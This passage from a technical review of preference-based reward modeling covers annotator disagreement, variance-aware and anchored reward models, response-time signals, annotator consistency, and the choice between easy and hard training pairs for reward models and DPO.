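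On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model could. That comparison treats a single model as predicting 100% of the votes for the response it scores higher, so its squared error on a 60–40 pair is at least 0.16. A soft-target model that predicts σ(Δ) = 0.6 would have no error on that pair. The result shows that several models represent disagreement better than one fixed ranking, but it doesn't show that they do so better than one calibrated model.

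### Giving each response a mean and a variance

MultiPref's ties and strength ratings contain information that vote shares leave out. Zhang and colleagues use this information in a reward model that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. An annotator's reward for A minus their reward for B then follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B.

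The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to give similar responses similar rewards. During training, it equals the share of annotators who declared a tie, multiplied by a constant that Zhang and colleagues tuned. The difference between the two rewards is converted into a rating using fixed intervals. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction is a slight preference, and a larger one is a significant preference. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities of the ratings and the distribution of annotators' votes.

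In both examples below, the two responses have equal mean rewards, so a model that predicted only the winner would give each response a 50% chance of winning. The standard deviation refers to the difference between the two rewards.

| Standard deviation | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 15.7% | 68.3% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
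| 2 | 22.7% | 17.5% | 19.7% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

The first row describes a near-tie, and the second describes a pair that divides people. The ordinal models described earlier cannot represent this difference. A drawback is that ρ comes from the votes, so it is available in training but not for a new pair. ρ may explain some ties that the model would otherwise have to learn to predict from the text.

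For HelpSteer2, which has separate ratings of each response, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classification model. It predicts what share of annotators would give a response each of the five possible scores, and ranks responses by their expected score. To find divisive responses, it multiplies the predicted shares for the lowest and highest scores. The product is 0.09 if each share is 30%, and 0.0025 if each is 5%.

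The mean-and-variance model instead subtracts a multiple of the two standard deviations from the gap between the means, and treats a low result as a sign of disagreement. The table shows results from repeating the earlier AUROC test on sharply divided pairs, in which random guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
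| Bradley–Terry, majority label | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, all ratings | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classification | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model was the best detector on MultiPref, where accuracy hardly changed. The classification model was the best detector on HelpSteer2, but its accuracy there was 2.4 points lower than Bradley–Terry's. The second row uses an older training loss that ignores ties and preference strength and treats the two rewards as independent. Its poor results suggest that much of the benefit comes from the ratings, and that adding a variance to the model isn't enough.

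An AUROC of 0.615 is still weak. About 11% of MultiPref pairs divide annotators this sharply. If the detection scores for contested and other pairs follow normal curves of equal width, about 20% of the pairs in the highest-scoring tenth would be contested. For HelpSteer2, the share would rise from 15% overall to about 30% in the classification model's highest-scoring tenth. These scores could help a developer decide where to buy more votes, but most of the flagged pairs would not be contested.

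Zhang and colleagues also used the classification model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a test of real user requests. They read the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive. In 21, some models complied and others refused, and 8 were unclear requests. They did not read a random sample for comparison, so it's hard to tell how much the ranking helped.

*Diffusion Reward Models* avoids choosing the shape of the score distribution in advance. Its model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating this 32 times gives a set of scores that can have several peaks. The paper compares these with HelpSteer2's human ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the predicted scores would have to move to match the human ones. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall mix of ratings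 for every response. For correctness, the model did better than the baseline on this measure but slightly worse on two others.

### Using anchors to measure the spread

A model with variances has a problem that Bradley–Terry models don't. If it learns only from which response won, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where r is the mean reward, s is its standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 leaves this probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues conclude that preferences alone cannot determine the scale of the rewards or of their spread.

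Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could also differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted winner. Winners alone therefore can't show whether people disagree more about one prompt than another, unless the model's structure happens to link the prompts.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with anchors, which are labels that record whether a single response is better than a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments put a response above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The two thresholds give two equations, which determine the mean and the standard deviation. In a simulation with known true values, the model with anchors recovered both.

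The proof assumes that anchor labels vary as people's opinions do. In the experiments on real data, the labels came from a Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models used as judges. Each source scored every response, and the thresholds marked off the bottom and top quarters of the scores. Each response therefore has one fixed label per source instead of a range of human opinions. The estimated spread may partly reflect how hard it is to predict that source's score from the text, rather than how much people disagree.

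The training objective is a soft-target loss on the preferences plus 0.1 times the loss on the anchors. Fang and colleagues counted each tie as half a vote for each side and dropped pairs whose votes were split equally. Three of the four datasets contain human votes. In the fourth, PersonalLLM, the votes come from ten reward models. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for models with 1 billion parameters.

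| Training method | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority label | 58.6% | 73.5% | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| Bradley–Terry, soft target | 44.7% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 48.1% | 68.7% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| Skywork anchors | 67.0% | 74.9% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 55.6% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 71.7% |
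| DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 58.6% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

Skywork anchors gave the best or joint-best result on every dataset. DeepSeek anchors beat the best model without anchors in only three of eight cases. At the 8-billion-parameter model size, all three kinds of anchor improved results on MultiPref by 2.4 to 4.8 points, but on HelpSteer2 the results ranged from 0.6 points worse to 0.6 points better.

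Some of the gain probably comes from imitating a better model. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above any model in the table, and its anchors train the new model to favor the responses that Skywork rates highly. A Bradley–Terry model trained with the same anchor labels would have shown how much the variance adds. On PPE-P's human preferences, the best 1-billion-parameter model with anchors scored between 0 and 1.2 points higher than the best one without them.

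The estimated mean and spread were strongly correlated without anchors and less correlated with them, which suggests that the model with anchors was learning two separate quantities. But Fang and colleagues didn't test whether the spread was larger for responses that divided human annotators, so their model can't be compared directly with the detectors above.

They did test whether the spread is useful for choosing responses. A language model wrote up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and the reward model picked the one with the highest mean reward plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The more of the spread they subtracted, the higher a separate reward model, UltraRM, scored the chosen responses. *Diffusion Reward Models* subtracted 0.4 standard deviations and found smaller gains, of less than 0.4 points on two public tests. Subtracting the spread makes sense when it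 reflects uncertainty about quality, but when it reflects differences in taste, this favors responses that few people dislike over responses that some people love. A score from a single judge such as UltraRM doesn't show how people who loved a rejected response would feel about the one chosen instead.

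## Stated strength, agreement and response time: whether the signals match

Vote shares are expensive because a developer has to pay several annotators to judge every pair. A single annotator can supply two cheaper signals, a rating of how strong the preference is and the time the judgment took. Psychologists have often found that people choose faster when they strongly prefer one option, and annotation software can record times at almost no cost. If these signals closely matched agreement among annotators, a developer could skip the extra votes.

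The signals are unlikely to match perfectly, even in theory, because stated strength and response time describe one person's preference, while agreement describes a group's. If half of annotators love a detailed answer and the other half hate it, each of them may choose quickly and state a strong preference, yet agreement is as low as it can be. The signals should match better on near-ties, where annotators ought to be both hesitant and divided.

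*ResponseRank*, published in December 2025, tests all three signals on MultiPref, which has four judgments per pair and a stated strength and response time for each judgment.

### Learning from the order of comparisons

An annotator who spends 40 seconds on a comparison may find the choice hard, or may just read slowly. The ResponseRank method therefore compares response times and other signals only within a group, such as the comparisons made by one annotator. It uses only the order of the signals to rank each group's comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, then trains the reward model to put its reward differences in the same order.

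The loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. For each comparison, let s be the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The probability that a comparison comes next in the ranking is its e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all comparisons not yet ranked. An anchor, an imaginary comparison with s fixed at 0, always ranks last. Because every real comparison ranks above the anchor, training with this loss also teaches the model to score chosen responses above rejected ones.

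The paper illustrates this with four comparisons from one group. The last column is calculated from the paper's example values of s.

| Comparison | Winner | Response time | s | Chance of coming next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | 1.2 s | 1.7 | 41% |
| 2 | a₂ | 1.7 s | 1.0 | 35% |
| 3 | b₃ | 1.7 s | 0.9 | 48% |
| 4 | b₄ | 2.3 s | 0.5 | 62% |
| Anchor | – | – | 0 | 100% |

Multiplying the last column gives this ranking a probability of 4.3%, compared with 0.8% if all 120 possible orders were equally likely. Training adjusts the reward model to raise that probability. (Comparisons 2 and 3 have the same response time, so in actual training the method would put them in separate rankings.)

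Suppose a ranking contains two comparisons, each with a reward difference of 1. The plain loss pushes each difference up with a strength of 0.27. The ranking loss pushes the stronger comparison's difference up with a strength of 0.58 and the weaker one's down with a strength of 0.15. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to σ(s) and the ranking loss equals the plain loss, so a developer can mix in data that has no strength signal.

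In simulations with only 50 training comparisons, the method worked best when response times followed preference strength exactly, raising accuracy from 77.7% with the plain loss to 82.1%. With more realistic, noisier times, accuracy rose only from 76.3% to 77.7%. Grouping was essential because the simulated annotators worked at different speeds. Without it, accuracy in the noisier simulation fell to 69.9%, which is 6.4 points lower than with the plain loss.

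### Agreement helped and response time did not

For the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MultiPref pairs, which numbered about 7,800 before they removed ties. To imitate ordinary data collection, they labeled each pair with one of its four judgments, chosen at random. The table shows average scores over 30 runs.

| Training method | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
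| Plain loss | 78.4% | 52.6% |
| Ranked by agreement | 80.0% | 55.6% |
| Ranked by stated strength | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Ranked by response time | 74.0% | 47.2% |
| Ranked at random | 76.3% | 47.7% |

Agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. Stated strength raised it by 0.6, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Response time did no better than a random order, and both scored about 5 points below the plain loss, so a bad strength signal lowers the score with this method.

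The results on held-out MultiPref pairs are harder to interpret. Even the random ranking beat the plain loss there, with 72.2% accuracy against 70.9%. But accuracy with the plain loss had reached 74.2% after two passes over the data, then fell after a third. The researchers conclude that the ranking loss limits overfitting.

A calculation suggests one way this could happen. If 75% of annotators prefer A in a large group of similar pairs, and the pairs are put into random rankings of two, the loss is lowest when A scores about 0.70 higher than B, compared with 1.10 under the plain loss. Random rankings therefore shrink reward differences, which may reduce overfitting but also makes the model underconfident.

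### What the agreement score contains

The agreement score gives each annotator 1 point for a significant preference, 0.5 for a slight one and 0 for a tie. Points for opposite responses cancel out, and the score is the absolute value of the average. It therefore reflects stated strength as well as agreement. Four slight preferences for A score 0.5, the same as two significant preferences for A and two ties. In effect, the experiment compares one person's stated strength with the average stated strength of four people.

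Averaging probably explains much of the advantage. One annotator's "slightly better" depends on their mood and how they use the scale, and averaging four ratings reduces this variation. The researchers also tried giving slight preferences 0.25 or 0.75 points, which made little difference. This suggests that the exact distance between "slightly" and "significantly" matters less than how many annotators prefer each response.

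Rankings based on agreement were also longer, with 4.6 comparisons on average. Stated strength has only two levels, so most of its rankings had two comparisons, and a third of comparisons had no partner and used the plain loss instead. Agreement gave better results with longer rankings, although it still beat the plain loss when rankings were limited to two comparisons. Some of the gap between the two signals may therefore come from how many levels each has.

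Ranking by agreement matched the plain loss's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs. But each of those pairs needed four annotators, so the developer would have to pay for 2.8 times as many judgments.

It is fairer to compare the ranking loss with other ways of using the same four votes. Turning the agreement score into a soft target raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points over the plain loss, and using the average preference as the target lowered it by 0.4. Neither change was statistically significant. The ranking loss seems to have made better use of the votes than soft targets did, at least on this benchmark. Its gains were concentrated in safety, math and the Ties prompts, and the improvement on Ties suggests that it also helped the model give equally good answers more similar scores.

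The agreement score ignores which side the sampled annotator was on. If three annotators significantly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, the score is 0.625. A quarter of the time, the label comes from the annotator who prefers B, and the method then treats B's win as a fairly strong preference. The researchers tested a version that gives such labels a negative strength. It did slightly better on MultiPref and slightly worse on RewardBench 2, but they consider both differences too small to mean much.

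### Response time mostly measured the length of the text

The researchers also calculated rank correlations between the signals in MultiPref. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put the comparisons in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. If quick choices indicated agreement, the correlation between response time and agreement would be strongly negative.

| Measures | Rank correlation |
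|---|---|
| Response time and text length, within annotator | +0.47 |
| Response time and agreement, all annotators together | −0.05 |
| Response time and agreement, within annotator | −0.08 |
| Response time and agreement, within annotator and similar text length | −0.05 |
| Text length and agreement, within annotator | −0.07 |

The correlation of −0.08 between response time and agreement is tiny. If the data are roughly normally distributed, the faster of two comparisons by the same annotator has the higher agreement only about 53% of the time. The correlation is also partly due to length, since longer texts take more time and annotators agree slightly less on them.

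The researchers' main explanation is that the recorded time covers more than the choice itself. MultiPref's annotators also answered several other questions and gave reasons for their choices, so a quick choice followed by a long explanation looks slow.

Evidence from a simpler task fits this explanation. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three annotators made scoring decisions about educational conversations in a median of 4.1 seconds. They disagreed more on slower decisions, with a correlation of 0.32. The simpler task is only part of the reason this result differs from MultiPref's. The study also used the median of the three annotators' times, which removes some of the noise in individual times.

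Reading habits could make response time a weaker signal even with a better timer. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read preference pairs, found that annotators tend to skip the later part of responses. A fast judgment may therefore come from someone who stopped reading early. In that study, reading less was not linked to more disagreement, so skipping would change response times without changing how much annotators disagree. A developer could test the explanation by separately recording when the annotator chooses, before asking any other questions.

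### Why quick choices should mean strong preferences

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to explain both what people choose and how long they take. In this model, a person gathers evidence until there is enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero and varies randomly, with an average drift v towards the better option. The person picks A when the evidence reaches a boundary a, and B when it reaches −a. A large difference in value between the options produces a strong drift, so the evidence reaches a boundary sooner.

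The chance of choosing A is σ(2av), which is the Bradley–Terry model with Δ = 2av. The average decision time is

a · tanh(av) / v,

or a² when v is zero. With a = 1, this gives:

| Δ | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

The average response time barely changes between a true tie (Δ = 0) and a 73% preference (Δ = 1), but it halves between a 98% preference (Δ = 4) and a 99.97% preference (Δ = 8). Individual times also vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 82% of the average for a true tie. To separate Δ = 0 from Δ = 1 by two standard errors, a developer would need about 850 response times for each pair, but only about 34 votes. To separate Δ = 4 from Δ = 8, the developer would need only about 9 response times, but about 230 votes.

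Even if the model is exactly right, response times provide little information about near-ties. They are most useful for measuring the strength of a preference when almost everyone makes the same choice. That may matter for training, because near-unanimous votes contain little information about the size of Δ, but it makes response time a poor way to find hard pairs.

### What the proofs about response time assume

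Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, turn this theory into a training loss. With a = 1, the drift equals the average choice (counting A as 1 and B as −1) divided by the average decision time. A loss built directly on this formula is sensitive to errors in the estimated decision times, so they design a loss for which small errors have almost no effect on the learned reward.

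They prove that this loss needs less data than the plain loss when the reward is a linear function of known features. The advantage grows with the size of the rewards. As preferences get stronger, people almost always pick the same winner, so the error grows exponentially with the plain loss but only polynomially with response times.

The proof assumes that choices follow the drift-diffusion model and that everyone shares the same reward function. It also needs a value for the time people spend on things other than deciding, such as reading. Sawarni and colleagues show that small errors in this value do little harm, but reading time varies widely between preference pairs, as MultiPref shows. Their experiments used only simulated response times, so they don't settle whether the method would work with people. Even the most realistic test, which used real images and prompts, took its preferences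 from a scoring model.

When people have different tastes, votes alone cannot reveal the average strength of preference in the population. Suppose 60% of people prefer A with a drift of 1 and 40% prefer B with a drift of 2. With a boundary of 1, A gets about 54% of the votes, but the average drift favors B. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that choices and response times together are enough to recover the average drift, even if each anonymous annotator judges only one pair.

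The crucial assumption is that all annotators have the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious. Someone with half the usual boundary and no preference decides in 0.25 units of time on average, as fast as someone with the usual boundary and a Δ of 8, so a careless annotator can appear to have a strong preference. When choices are random, these errors cancel out across many people, but a careless annotator with a slight preference would get too much weight. Grouping judgments by annotator prevents this but requires knowing who made each one, a requirement Echenique and colleagues wanted to avoid.

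Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. With response times, the estimated average preference had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the average of estimates made separately for each person. Without response times, the similarity was about 0.993, so the improvement was small. The task is also much simpler than comparing two long texts. They note that standard datasets for training language models don't record response times, and MultiPref records only the total time.

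In another theoretical paper, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) make a stronger claim. They study a model that predicts a new person's next choice from a few earlier ones. They argue that adapting correctly to unseen people is impossible from choices alone, even with unlimited data, but that response times make it possible.

The impossibility proof covers only a simplified transformer with a single linear attention layer, which has to recover each person's preferences by applying one fixed linear rule to a summary of their choices. No such rule works for everyone. But under the paper's assumptions, enough varied choices by one person determine that person's preferences, and ordinary logistic regression could recover them. Response times may still make the problem easier for a simple model.

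### Do annotators repeat their own choices?

Agreement and response time are indirect measures of how firmly a person prefers one response. Asking the same person again is a more direct test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), ten people returned after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% for comparisons first rated "much better" and 58.6% for those rated "slightly better".

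These rates suggest that stated strength reflects how stable a choice is, but the evidence is weak. The 15-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, and that figure doesn't account for each person contributing several comparisons.

The rates also give rough reward differences if we assume that a person's two choices are independent and that nobody declares a tie. Repeating a "much better" choice 73.9% of the time then means picking one's usual favorite about 85% of the time, which corresponds to a Δ of 1.7. For "slightly better", the figures are 71% and 0.9. By this estimate, a "much better" preference is about twice as strong as a "slightly better" one, but still far from certain. The estimates would be too low if people switched to a tie, and too high if they remembered the first session.

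If people change their own choices this often, that could account for much of the disagreement between annotators. If everyone had identical tastes, two people would agree about as often as one person repeats a choice, and the 68% repeat rate is within the range of 63% to 77% agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2022. The repeat and agreement rates come from different tasks, though. The returning participants were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had chosen pairs with substantial differences, which should make choices more stable than usual.

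### Annotators often miss a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly annotators hold to a choice right after making it, using a method from psychology in which researchers secretly swap what a person has chosen. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of these choices, Wu showed participants the selected response by itself on a new page and asked for a written reason. For four of the 20 pairs, Wu instead showed the response they had not chosen, under a heading that identified it as their selection.

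Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 people reported none of their four swaps. Language models, with some human checking, then sorted the written reasons by which response each one described.

| Written reason | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Points out the swap | 9.0% |
| Fits the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

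In one case, a participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed a response that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% figure makes these preferences seem less meaningful than they were. In about a third of cases, the written reason still fit the original choice, so the person apparently remembered something about it. Only a fifth of the reasons clearly defended the swapped-in response. The page also hid the original response, while many professional annotation tools keep both responses in view. Ordinary annotation software doesn't swap responses, so the experiment doesn't show that the recorded choices were wrong.

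People who can justify a response they rejected may also give plausible reasons that played no part in their real choices, which casts doubt on the explanations annotators give after choosing. This matters for datasets such as HelpSteer3 and MultiPref, which collect reasons along with preferences, and for researchers who use those reasons to explain disagreement.

Wu also argues that swaps are easiest to miss on close pairs, where they would do the most damage to a reward model. The evidence that they are easiest to miss there comes from language-model judges, which accepted a false account of their choice more often when their preference was "weak". But "weak" here means that the judge had disagreed with the human label, and a judge can do that without finding the responses nearly equal. Wu doesn't report whether the people in the human experiment missed more swaps on close pairs.

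Wu reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained new reward models. Reversing the labels of the pairs with the smallest margins almost eliminated the average reward difference on test pairs, while reversing those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The first result is hard to reconcile with the Fudan group's finding that flipping labels with negative estimated strength in the same dataset improved training, so the two experiments probably selected quite different pairs.

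## Whether to train on easy or hard pairs

For Llama 3, Meta discarded every pair with a weak stated preference. Other researchers have tested this kind of selection by sorting pairs by the difference between two model-generated scores. Some get the best results from easy pairs, where the scores are far apart, and others from hard pairs, where the scores are close.

### Reward models trained on easy pairs

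In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on HH-RLHF and sorted the pairs by the absolute reward difference |Δ|. They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest differences and used these to train language models with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the language models' responses with the chosen responses in the test data. The table shows each method's win rate at its best subset size.

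| Base model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (top 40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (top 60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (top 50%) |

The gains of about 10 points for the two larger models are too big to be chance, although picking the best of several subset sizes inflates the results for both kinds of subset. It's less clear why the language models improved, because the reward models' accuracy hardly changed. Their average predicted preference σ(Δ) for the chosen response, which Lin and colleagues call "calibrated accuracy", did rise. But if that average rises while accuracy stays the same, the model has only become more confident. Larger reward differences also act like a weaker penalty, so part of the gain could come from stronger optimization, unless the researchers rescaled the rewards.

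Lin and colleagues justify their selection by comparing two losses. The expected loss counts each response according to its true probability of winning, and the empirical loss uses only the recorded label. If the recorded winner has probability p, the two losses differ by (1 − p)Δ. They give the average squared difference as

[Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] × E(Δ²),

and conclude that the best data has a high and consistent p.

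The formula doesn't quite support this conclusion. Splitting the average into two factors requires them to be uncorrelated, but p is σ(Δ), and the second factor grows with the reward differences. Without the split, the squared difference for a single pair is zero at a tie, peaks at about 0.08 near Δ = 1.3 and falls to 0.02 at Δ = 3. By this measure, exact ties would be ideal training data. The slope of the loss supports the conclusion better, because training follows the slope. One label's slope differs from the expected slope by 1 − p, which is 0.50 for a tie and only 0.05 at Δ = 3.

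Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, also favor easy pairs. They assume access to an oracle, a reward model that gives the true reward, so that errors in measuring difficulty can't distort the comparison. Easy pairs consistently gave better reward models than hard ones, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. The advantage remained when they added noise to the reward estimates. (The ICLR website lists the paper without saying whether it appeared at a workshop or the main conference.)

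### Reward models trained on hard pairs

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends training on hard pairs instead. DPO defines a response's implicit reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. Qi and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter DPO-trained language model to calculate the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. They kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest values and used them to train a separate 2-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench.

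| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 70.5% | 68.0% | 71.1% |

Training on the hard pairs beat training on a random sample on every dataset, but beat training on the full data only on SHP. Length explains some of the gain. On Skywork, training on the longest 10% of pairs gave 73.0%, about a quarter of the way from the random result to the hard one.

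Qi and colleagues also tested a method from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) that favors easy pairs. It beat random selection on all four datasets where they tried it, though by less than their own method did. The comparison is a little unfair, because Gao and colleagues designed their method to remove only the hardest part of a dataset, and Qi and colleagues used it to remove 90%.

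The theoretical case for hard pairs is that the gradient of the plain loss shrinks as Δ grows, so a pair with a small positive difference affects training more than one with a large difference. But Qi and colleagues measure Δ with one model and train another. A DPO model starts out identical to its reference model, so its implicit reward difference is exactly zero for every pair, and the loss at first weights easy and hard pairs equally.

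### A larger push helps only if the label is right

The gradient argument also assumes correct labels. Suppose that a reward model scores the better response Δ above the worse one, and that a share q of the labels on such pairs are right. A right label pushes the difference up by σ(−Δ), and a wrong one pushes it down by σ(Δ). The average push towards the right answer is

qσ(−Δ) − (1 − q)σ(Δ) = q − σ(Δ).

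| Pairs | Δ | Labels that are right | Push from a right label | Push from a wrong label | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, carefully checked | 0 | 95% | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.45 |
| Hard, noisy | 0 | 55% | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.05 |
| Hard, mostly mislabeled | 0 | 30% | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Easy | 2 | 99% | +0.12 | −0.88 | +0.11 |

A hard pair is worth about four easy ones for training when the labels are carefully checked. When labels on hard pairs are right only 55% of the time, a hard pair is worth less than half an easy one, even though each label still changes the model four times as much as a correct label on an easy pair.

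The problem is worse for pairs that the selecting model ranks in the opposite order to the label. At a recorded difference of −2, the push towards the recorded winner is 0.88, so such a pair is especially useful if the label is right but especially harmful if it is wrong. Qi and colleagues leave negative differences out of their argument because they say well-aligned data shouldn't contain them, but their selection starts with the most negative ones.

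These pairs are common. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a reward model to check the labels in five public DPO datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. If the model Qi and colleagues used disagrees with the labels about as often, the "hardest" 10% of UltraFeedback consists entirely of pairs it ranks opposite to their labels, and few of them are near-ties.

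One of the paper's own results suggests that the hardest pairs may do harm. On SHP, training on the hardest 5% of pairs gave a score of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the hardest 10% and 71.1% for the hardest 15%. The 5% subset had about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback subset that scored 73.3%, so a shortage of data is probably not the whole explanation.

### Results for DPO

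For training a language model directly on the pairs, most of the evidence favors removing at least the hardest ones. Lin and colleagues repeated their experiment with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, ranking pairs by the difference in implicit reward between the two responses. Training on the 60% of pairs with the largest differences gave a win rate of 73.6%, versus 66.8% for all pairs and 62.2% for the best random subset. Wibisono and colleagues also found that easy pairs worked better for DPO and for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt.

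In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao and colleagues rank pairs by their validation loss and train on those with the lowest loss, starting with the easiest. They argue that the hardest pairs exceed what a model of a given size can learn. The best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

Qi and colleagues found the reverse for DPO too, but by a small margin. On AlpacaEval 2, training on the hardest 10% of pairs beat training on a random 10% by 0.9 to 1.3 points on each of four datasets. With 805 test prompts, the standard error of each score is about as large as these gains, so only the consistency across datasets suggests a real effect. The random subset came within 1.3 points of the full dataset or beat it, so 10% of the pairs was nearly enough for DPO whether they were chosen by difficulty or at random.

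Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied difficulty by constructing pairs instead of selecting them. They generated 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with ArmoRM and formed pairs from seven points in the range of scores, giving 21 combinations. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
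|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 2 below | 48.2% |
| Highest of 200 | 2 below | 48.1% |
| Highest of 200 | Lowest of 200 | 43.1% |
| 2 above | 1 above | 34.6% |
| Highest of 200 | 2 above | 25.9% |

Pairs with small score differences did badly, but pairs with the largest possible difference weren't best either. The rejected response caused the problem, since using the highest-scoring response as the chosen one did no harm. A model may learn little from avoiding the worst of 200 responses, which it would rarely write anyway. Xiao and colleagues also saw the lowest training loss on the pairs with the largest difference and suspect overfitting, as the Fudan group did with its highest band.

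This experiment doesn't completely isolate difficulty. Pairs of responses with similar high scores differ from typical pairs in quality as well as in score gap, and both the labels and the measure of difficulty came from ArmoRM.

### Giving hard pairs to supervised fine-tuning

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep the hard pairs but train on them with a different loss. They measure a pair's difficulty by the gap between the ratings that language models gave its two responses in UltraFeedback. When they divided the dataset into three difficulty bands and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each, performance fell steadily from the easiest band to the hardest.

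They attribute this to likelihood displacement. DPO rewards a model for widening the gap in log probability between the chosen and rejected responses, which can happen even when both become less likely. If training lowers the log probability of the chosen response by 1 and that of the rejected response by 3, the loss improves although the model is less likely to write the better answer. Displacement happens most easily when the two responses are similar.

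The MixDPO method first runs DPO on the pairs from easy to hard, stopping before the 7,387 hardest. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on those hardest pairs, which makes the chosen response more likely and ignores the rejected one. This makes sense for near-ties, because the model can learn from a good response without also learning to avoid another good one. The table shows win rates for Llama 3 8B.

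| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO (Gao and colleagues) | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

MixDPO did much better on AlpacaEval 2 but worse on Arena-Hard, which has more demanding prompts. The AlpacaEval gain depended heavily on which pairs went to supervised fine-tuning. Sending 18,653 pairs there instead of 7,387 cut the length-adjusted score to 6.5%, and sending 30,653 cut it to 3.8%, about where the model had started. Measuring difficulty with a reward model gave 7.1%. When Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the data with the next hardest, the score fell to 8.7%. That drop removes the method's entire advantage over plain DPO on that measure, though they present the result as a sign of robustness because it is close to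 the baselines.

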